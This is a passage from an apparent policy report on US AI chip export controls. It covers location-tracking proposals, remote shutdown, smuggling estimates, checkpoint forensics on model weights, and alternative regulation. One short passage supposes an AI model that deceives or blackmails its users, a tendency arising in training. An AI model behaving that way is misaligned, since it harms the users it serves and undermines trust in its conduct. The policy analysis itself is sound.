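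Supporters of tracking want it for a narrower purpose, which is to detect smuggling. If an exporter sells a chip to a buyer in Malaysia and later finds it in China, someone probably broke the rules, whatever the chip is computing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Location checks could help against this smuggling, but they would do little to enforce a ban on some kind of training, because an owner can break such a ban without moving any chips.

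Closing that gap would mean looking more closely at customers than a location check does. Hoefer asks Congress to monitor who acquires the chips and how they use them, but other critics of tracking object to such monitoring. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, warns that even hinting at a duty to report customers' computing tasks would alarm friendly governments and companies.

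### New openings for attackers

If someone outside a data centre can query or control a chip, attackers can try to do the same. Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. In the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its security chief calls built-in remote shutdown "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, adds that American and allied armed forces use the same chips, so a flaw in a tracking function could expose where sensitive systems are. Such a flaw could remain in old chips for as long as they were in use.

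Both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the access feature. Only one commercial phone included the chip.

The comparison fits location checks poorly. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a US advocacy group's defence of the bill, explains that a chip's owner could run the check as ordinary software, which would time a signal and have no access to the data or the model. The bill also rules out requiring a "kill switch", a function for disabling a chip remotely. Nvidia itself accepts that optional software under the user's control is not a back door.

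The security argument is much stronger against remote shutdown, the hardware control that would do most to stop a forbidden training run. The expiring licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would work this way. Congress may go beyond location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Senate version of the bill asks two departments to study ways of modifying chips that buyers obtained illegally. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose next year that every advanced chip confirm its licence before connecting, according to the news site Infobae.

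### The burden on honest companies

Hoefer predicts "regulatory theater", in which honest companies pay for tracking systems and chase false alarms while smugglers keep reselling chips through shell companies and third countries. Neuffer objects to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

The direct cost looks small next to the $500 million or more it takes to design one leading AI chip. CSIS estimates under $1 million for a firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers to time the signals. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and staff to investigate alerts, which CSIS does not estimate. The bill's 180-day deadline would be a more serious problem if companies had to change the chips themselves, since major design changes take two to three years. A software check avoids the redesign.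 Doubts about feasibility have also weakened since March, because Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply.

Smugglers would face a burden too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) points out that anyone running a large data centre on smuggled chips would have to fake the locations of many thousands of them. Not all of the industry opposes the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies told congressional leaders that verification would bring faster export approvals and higher sales.

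### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Flynn expects Chinese companies to advertise their chips as "tracking-free", which would force America's allies to choose between faster American hardware and a Chinese product they might consider more private. CSIS also sees opportunities for chipmakers in Europe and Israel. It draws a comparison with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of worries about US control through its software.

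China has already raised this objection. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who believed Nvidia could already track its chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied it. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) identifies the American plans for location checks as a key reason for the summons. Congress had not passed such a requirement, so the proposal alone was enough to cause trouble for Nvidia. China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

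Buyers elsewhere can switch only if another supplier has chips to sell. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Two weeks later, Huawei's Eric Xu admitted that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no current plans to expand abroad, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

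The switch is well under way in China. Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments there fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). But US limits on sales and Beijing's approval rule for imports explain much of that change, so it is weak evidence about the effect of tracking. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would keep foreign customers, because without the checks the United States would have to refuse sales to whole regions where smuggling is common.

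Most countries have few alternative chip suppliers today. A software check introduced next year is therefore less likely to drive customers to rival chipmakers than meters built into chips, which would spread slowly enough for those rivals to catch up.

### Control in the hands of one state

Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the ability to track and disable the world's AI chips would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". Tracking and shutdown would affect other countries differently.

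A foreign government could use location records to estimate how much computing power a country has and where it is kept. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would hold the records and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that data centre operators already log each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about the work being done than an approximate location can. Kellerman points out that the US government could subpoena the companies for their location records.

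Remote shutdown would go further, because it would reach chips that a country had already bought. A foreign hospital or ministry would need American consent for as long as it used the chips. American officials might never have to use the power, since the threat could be enough in a trade dispute.

Buyers would also have to trust every future US administration. Chatham House describes recent US policy as "inconsistent and mercurial". President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's main rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, then relaxed controls on some advanced chips while putting a 25% tariff on them. Chatham House advises smaller powers to be careful about basing their security on AI systems they do not control.

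A buyer can depend on a supplier even when the product has no shutdown function. Kellerman notes that the F-35 has no kill switch, but it relies on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States could withhold. AI chips need software updates too, though an owner can usually keep running an old version.

Citizens have a similar worry about their own governments. The Cato Institute sees open models as a safeguard against a top-down system in which officials could interfere with people's access to information or services. Its argument is about weights, but a government that could switch off chips could interfere in the same way.

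The shared control that Aguirre and Gomes propose would answer much of the objection, but a country that built the function first would control it alone until others joined. Those other countries would have a reason to make their own chips, and a later restriction that relied on the function would not work on those chips.

### Whether one control can hold

Chatham House warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Smugglers move chips through third countries, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models at a fraction of its American rivals' costs despite the export controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint.

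Controls can slow people down even if they can be evaded, and Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies. It proposes adding thresholds on training compute, limits on who can query a model and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers. Evading all of these controls would be harder than evading one. This is a good argument against relying on chip controls alone, but it gives no reason to drop them.

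### What they would do instead

The critics' alternative has four parts, and different people stress different ones.

The simplest approach is to enforce existing law. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes people who use hammers to hurt others, and no special law dictates how to make hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trading already apply to people who break them with AI. Perault would train prosecutors to build such cases and help agencies share information. He prefers this to rules on development because start-ups cannot afford the lawyers those rules would require. He wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups.

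Some would add rules for particular uses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, and that a compute threshold would miss the small model. A Texas bill, HB 1709, for example, would have required larger companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment when they used AI in decisions that affected people's access to jobs, banking, insurance or healthcare.

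Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the same bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* to argue that rules on use can be more onerous than rules on developers. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Britain regulates only the use of AI. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that one regulator for the underlying models would remove overlapping rules.

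A third part is better intelligence on buyers. CSIS wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, to have more investigators, including officers posted to places such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. CSIS would also require cloud companies to verify their customers as banks do. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports tracking, favours a second bill that would pay people who report smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The Information Technology Industry Council also wants more money and staff for BIS, so this part has support on both sides of the tracking debate.

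The last part of this view is defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that society should become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. This could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring outbreaks and storing protective equipment to defend against pathogens, and repairing software faster to defend against hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because rules for AI companies are easier for governments to justify than rules for society at large.

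### If the model itself is dangerous

These measures suit harms such as fraud and discrimination, where a court can identify the person responsible and order compensation. They suit the pathogen example much less well, because someone willing to start an epidemic is unlikely to fear a lawsuit, and the punishment would come after the deaths. Liability might persuade a developer to test a model more carefully, but it would not by itself let officials stop the model's release.

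Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a model's tendency to deceive people, arise during training, and users have little ability to detect them. If a model blackmailed its users, a rule about how people may use it would be pointless. Lawmakers would also have to predict the dangerous uses of a technology that keeps gaining abilities.

They propose regulating the companies, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The law could then cover a company's security, staff vetting and internal use of models without tracking chips. Officials would know whom to question and would have legal power over them, but the $1 billion threshold would miss smaller developers and foreign ones outside the law's reach.

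A government that relied on use-based rules alone until 2029 would have trained prosecutors and better records of chip buyers. It would probably lack the power to halt a training run and would have no way to detect one in progress. It might still act quickly against a closed model from a domestic company, as the US government did with Claude Fable. If the weights were already public, or the developer were abroad, the government would depend mainly on its defences, which would work equally well against a stolen model or one from a country outside any agreement. But defences such as stocks and monitoring systems take years to build, so a government would have to start before it knew which danger it faced.

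## How many AI chips regulators cannot account for

How much a government would gain by tracking AI chips depends on how many it cannot already account for. Smugglers may have taken a chip to a country where US law forbids it, outsiders may not know which company owns it, or it may sit in a well-known data centre and run work for a customer whose name only the owner knows. Researchers have estimated the size of all three groups, with wide margins of error, and the figures for rented computing power are among the least reliable.

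### What the United States has banned since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export AI chips to China if they exceeded set limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted A100 and H100. A year later the department restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the best chips of its generation but very fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models.

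*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of these chips Nvidia sold to Chinese buyers while the sales were legal.

| Chip | On sale to China until | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
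| H20 | April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

Including some smaller sales by AMD, the total is a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents. This is the most reliable number on the subject because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy the much faster H200. Shipments at first stalled over conditions in the approvals, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the US government now lets Nvidia sell both chips to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

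The permission to sell H200s to China makes smuggling harder to recognise. Before December 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was almost certainly smuggled. Now an inspector would also need to know when the owner bought it and from whom to tell whether it was.

US rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, including Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes a proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, that would close this route. The number of chips involved could be large. Mahadik cites an Epoch AI count of more than 275,000 Nvidia AI chips that Malaysia imported in 2024 and 2025, though many of those will serve customers with no connection to China.

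### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, finds that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI reached these figures by two methods. One starts from the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then raised the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The median estimate by this method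 is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who use no dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with values drawn at random from each range (Monte Carlo simulation) and averaged the results.

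The two medians are close, which is mildly reassuring, but the two methods share some evidence. Several smuggling cases appear in both, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be among those covered by the largest US indictment. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so if both are wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

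The estimate depends most on the assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI drew this assumption mainly from detection rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. It reasons that detecting smuggling is easier than preventing it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

Most of the other published figures are related, so they provide less independent confirmation than they appear to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS's model gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled during 2024. ChinaTalk projected that figure forward through 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's.

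| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The last two rows describe the same smuggling. The number of H100-equivalents is higher because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and a B200, a common Blackwell model, does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. In an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an unnamed estimate of "over 450,000" chips, which is probably Epoch AI's 466,000 and not a separate finding. Some press accounts, including Mahadik's, credit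 Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips, nearly twice the top of the range in its own report.

Customs records provide a check that does not rely on dealers or indictments. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest US case, about $2.5 billion for 80,000 chips, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, since countries record goods in transit differently and not every server contains AI chips. But the gap is more consistent with hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips than with tens of thousands.

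Even 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of this stock, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 18 days if someone gathered the chips in one place and ran them at full speed.

### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk also tried to count all the AI chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad. One writer added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented computing power, and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague, who compared notes with the first writer only at the end, estimated the total from the compute that China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million.

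Agreement between two independent methods is stronger evidence than agreement among three versions of one method. However, ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth and says a tight estimate is impossible, so the close agreement between two such rough figures is partly luck.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, fewer than ChinaTalk's total. About 1.1 million come from official purchases and domestic production, and the rest is the median estimate for smuggling. Much of the difference between the two totals is probably rented computing power, which Epoch AI leaves out. If so, Chinese companies may get about as much compute by renting from foreign providers as from smuggling, and a system that found every smuggled chip would still miss the rented compute.

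### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They write that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group, and 3.36 million to "other" owners. These figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

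The "traced" chips have been assigned to owners by estimate, and nobody has followed individual chips from the factory. Nvidia tells investors that its five largest customers bring in a little over half its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, for example, and about 13% to Meta in 2025. These estimates are good enough to identify the big owners, but they would not help an inspector find a particular rack of servers.

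The owners of the 3.36 million "other" chips include specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that want their own machines, and national laboratories, according to the Epoch AI guide to the data. Epoch AI cannot split the total among them because many are private companies that publish little. An untraced chip is therefore usually one whose owner has never had a reason to disclose it publicly. Epoch AI also counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone installs them, so some are still in a warehouse or on a ship.

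The two groups overlap. Nvidia and its distributors first sold nearly all the smuggled chips to buyers outside China, and many of those buyers would fall under "other". If all of them did, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of that category, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. A chip with a known owner can still be in the wrong place, for instance if a cloud company in Malaysia buys it and sends it on to Shanghai.

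Koopmanschap and Barten guess that researchers could trace many of the "other" chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. The limit is shaky. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "other". The error was about a million H100-equivalents, as large as the estimated gap.

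### What investigators have found

Most public information about particular smugglers comes from accusations. A few cases on Epoch AI's list ended in an admission. In one, the Hao Global case, prosecutors and a defendant agreed in a plea deal that 1,776 H100s were believed to have reached China. The two largest entries on the list, which together make up almost 90% of the alleged total, are unproven.

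The larger of the two cases involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that several of its employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China through brokers. The indictment gives a value only for the servers that arrived in April and May 2025, $510 million, although prosecutors say the front company had nowhere to store most of what it ordered. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went to China.

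The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so may be awaiting installation or have gone to lawful buyers, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. According to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*, the US and Singaporean governments are investigating, and Bloomberg has reported that a company linked to a Megaspeed executive may have helped smuggle chips to a data centre in Shanghai. Nvidia says that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia staff visited them.

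On-site inspections can fail to detect chip smuggling. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers installed chips in permitted countries, let inspectors see them, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China.

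For *Covert Compute*, published in September, the non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data instead of relying on informants. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were hidden inside much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. About Megaspeed, it said only that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

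These records are better evidence than an anonymous broker's claims, but they cover only about $15 million in shipments and purchases, while the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations involve billions. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, so it would have missed any that a smuggler declared as "computer parts". Its work proves that the routes exist but provides almost no evidence of how many chips move through them.

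### Traces in published weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published evidence from a method he calls checkpoint forensics. It identifies the type of chip used to train a model from the finished model's weights, without relying on brokers or customs forms.

Before training starts, the developer's software fills the network with random-looking starting values. A formula produces them from a single number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. The chip's processing units share the work of writing these values, and the number of units determines where in the network each value lands. The main data centre versions of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, have 132 units. Among its Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

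Training then overwrites nearly every value, but some survive, especially those for words or symbols that never occurred in the training data and so were never adjusted. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that would reproduce the surviving values.

The method passed two kinds of test. DePue applied it to 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used, and it gave the right answer every time. That rules out frequent mistakes but not occasional ones, since a method that misread one model in eight would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score. The tests on real chips are more persuasive, because coincidence cannot plausibly explain how closely the results matched. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected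 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

Six Chinese models released since April 2026 match the Blackwell pattern: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies match the Hopper pattern, as do the models DePue tested from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun.

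The evidence is uneven across the six models. DePue ran physical tests only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Someone could also set up AMD's MI300X chip to leave the same pattern. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five, and the US restricts exports of the MI300X to China. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, adds that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results. Two days after publication, the public code covered five sets of weights, and no outside group had repeated all the physical tests.

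Even a perfect match identifies only the chip that wrote the starting values. The developer could have created them on one machine and trained the model on another. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or how the companies got access to them. If Moonshot rented Blackwells in Thailand, it probably broke no US rule, but if it had them in China without a licence, someone broke one. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the company of both buying servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, but the weights of its Kimi K3 model would look the same either way.

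The method also cannot detect smuggling within the Hopper generation, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern. The H800 was legal to sell to China for a year, the H100 was not, and Nvidia may now sell the H200 there.

This evidence also does not establish how many chips were smuggled. DePue estimates that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, or around 30,000 H100-equivalents, but this depends on guesses about how long each run took and how much data it used. Even if all of those chips were smuggled, they would make up less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips.

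Checkpoint forensics may also stop being useful soon. It works only on models with published weights, and now that developers know about it, they can easily create the starting values on a different chip.

### What would narrow the estimates

Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. More calculations based on the same newspaper reports will not change that, but random inspections might. If officials picked exported servers at random and checked whether each was where the buyer said, they could estimate how many had gone missing without relying on cases where smugglers happened to get caught. They would have to test the chips rather than just read their serial numbers, which can be copied. Location verification could check many more chips, provided owners could not easily fake the result.

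Trials would help clarify the largest cases. A verdict in the Supermicro case could show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China, and seized records might identify customers whom prosecutors have not yet charged. Knowing how much reached China would also test Epoch AI's assumption that one arrest reveals a long history of earlier shipments.

Ownership is easier to establish, because the sellers already hold much of the information. Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors have invoices, while Epoch AI has to infer purchases from remarks to investors. A government that required those companies to report each sale and resale could replace many of the inferences with records. It would still have to catch false records, as the Supermicro allegations show, and the supply chain is long. According to Tavenner's interview, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller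 before it reaches its user.

Regulators need a different source of information about rented computing power. ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot know how much compute China uses without some information from cloud companies and, like CSIS, wants know-your-customer rules that require those companies to identify their clients. Developers could provide some of the missing information by naming the hardware they trained on, but few do. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site and found that most gave little or no information about their training hardware.

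A sales register that opened in 2027 would not show where smugglers took a server in 2025, so the courts and intelligence agencies offer the best hope of a narrower estimate for chips already in China.

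## How chip location verification works and what it misses

Whether owners can fake a location check depends on the method. The most widely discussed method, ping-based location verification, measures how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a computer whose location officials know. No message travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be close to that computer.

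### Timing a reply

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made an early case for the method in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that chipmakers could soon do it with software alone. A later plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors and lays out the process in more detail:

1. The operator, which could be a government or a chipmaker, rents servers in data centres whose positions it can confirm.
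2. The chip's owner adjusts the firewall so that the servers and the chip can communicate.
3. The chip connects to a server and proves its identity through attestation, using a secret key that the factory stored inside it.
4. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server's own clock measures the round trip.
5. The server does this about 20 times, keeps the shortest time and converts it into a distance.
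6. Several servers combine their distances to find the area where the chip must be.

The server keeps the shortest time because a busy network can slow a message down but cannot speed it up. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages along. That processor must never hold a copy of the key, or it could answer without the chip.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest part, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

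Radio and satellite links are somewhat faster, because light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. Even at that speed, a 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore, and Hainan is well beyond that distance.

### Narrowing the area

A single server can only place a chip within a circle around itself. Suppose the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km from both Singapore and Penang, and servers in those two cities each get a reply after 4 milliseconds. Each reply time puts the chip within 400 km of that server. The cities are about 600 km apart, so the two circles overlap in a strip 200 km across at its widest and about 530 km long, with about a seventh of the area of either circle. More servers would shrink the strip further.

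Real networks are slower than the physical limit because cables do not run straight and routers add delay. Converting every delay to a distance at 200 km per millisecond would therefore make the circles larger than necessary. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that the servers first time messages among themselves. Because the servers' positions are known, these timings show how far a message usually gets in a given time, which allows tighter circles.

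The tighter circles are easier to cheat, because an owner with a private fibre line that carries no other traffic could get unusually fast replies, making a chip look closer than it is. IAPS names this as a risk from well-equipped opponents. The physical limit doesn't have this weakness, so an operator could use the tight circles for routine checks and the physical limit when it needs proof.

The method's precision depends on the region. Researchers have located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 servers, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. Smugglers move chips through countries such as Malaysia, where some network traffic between two domestic sites may pass through another country and arrive late. *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls for testing the method in these countries before anyone relies on the results.

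The method has a wide margin for error in Malaysia because China is so far away, but a narrower one in Taiwan. The strait between Taiwan and mainland China is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server beside a data centre on Taiwan's side would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not on the mainland. South Korea has the same problem with North Korea. Taiwan and South Korea would both need many servers close to the chips.

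### Why delay cannot fake a location

An owner can easily slow a reply, for instance by sending it through another country. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of each circle. If the Kuala Lumpur owner held back every reply for 4 milliseconds, both circles would grow from 400 km to 800 km, and the operator would know less about where the chip was. But the true position would still be inside both circles, so an owner can't use delay to make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia.

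This holds only if the operator treats each reply time as setting a maximum distance. If the operator used it to estimate the actual distance, an owner could shift the chip's apparent position by delaying replies to some servers more than others.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in China or in Malaysia on a poor connection. To catch smugglers, the rules would have to require owners to show that their chips are in a permitted country, and treat failure to do so as a reason to investigate.

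### Other ways to find a chip

Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET compared this method with the alternatives in a 2026 report. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in an interview that they judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A method meets these criteria if officials can confirm its result, it locates the chip precisely enough, the result is hard to fake, and officials can run the check repeatedly.

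| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and examine the chips | Takes a lot of staff and money | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | A parcel does not show where the chip was running | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | The owner can stage or fake the video | No |
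| Inventory tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | The owner controls the records | No |
| GPS | The chip works out its position from satellites | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal | No |
| Network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | Owners can disguise the connection | No |
| Ping-based verification | Servers time the chip's replies | Gives a broad area, and only for chips that are connected | Yes |

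All the methods that failed were too weak on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods. But GPS signals are unreliable inside data centres, and a smuggler could feed the receiver false ones. Officials who want to know which country a chip is in are better off with a less precise method that is hard to fake.

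Smugglers have misled inspectors with copied serial numbers, but these would not pass a ping check, because the chip has to sign the reply with a key that a copied label does not contain.

Feldgoise recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, and treat on-site inspection as a useful supplement to ping checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), written for IAPS, proposes a similar arrangement in which ping checks would cover every connected chip and an odd result would trigger a video call or a visit. Avellar notes that video calls are easier to fake than visits because an owner could use AI to generate the pictures.

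### What the checks would cost

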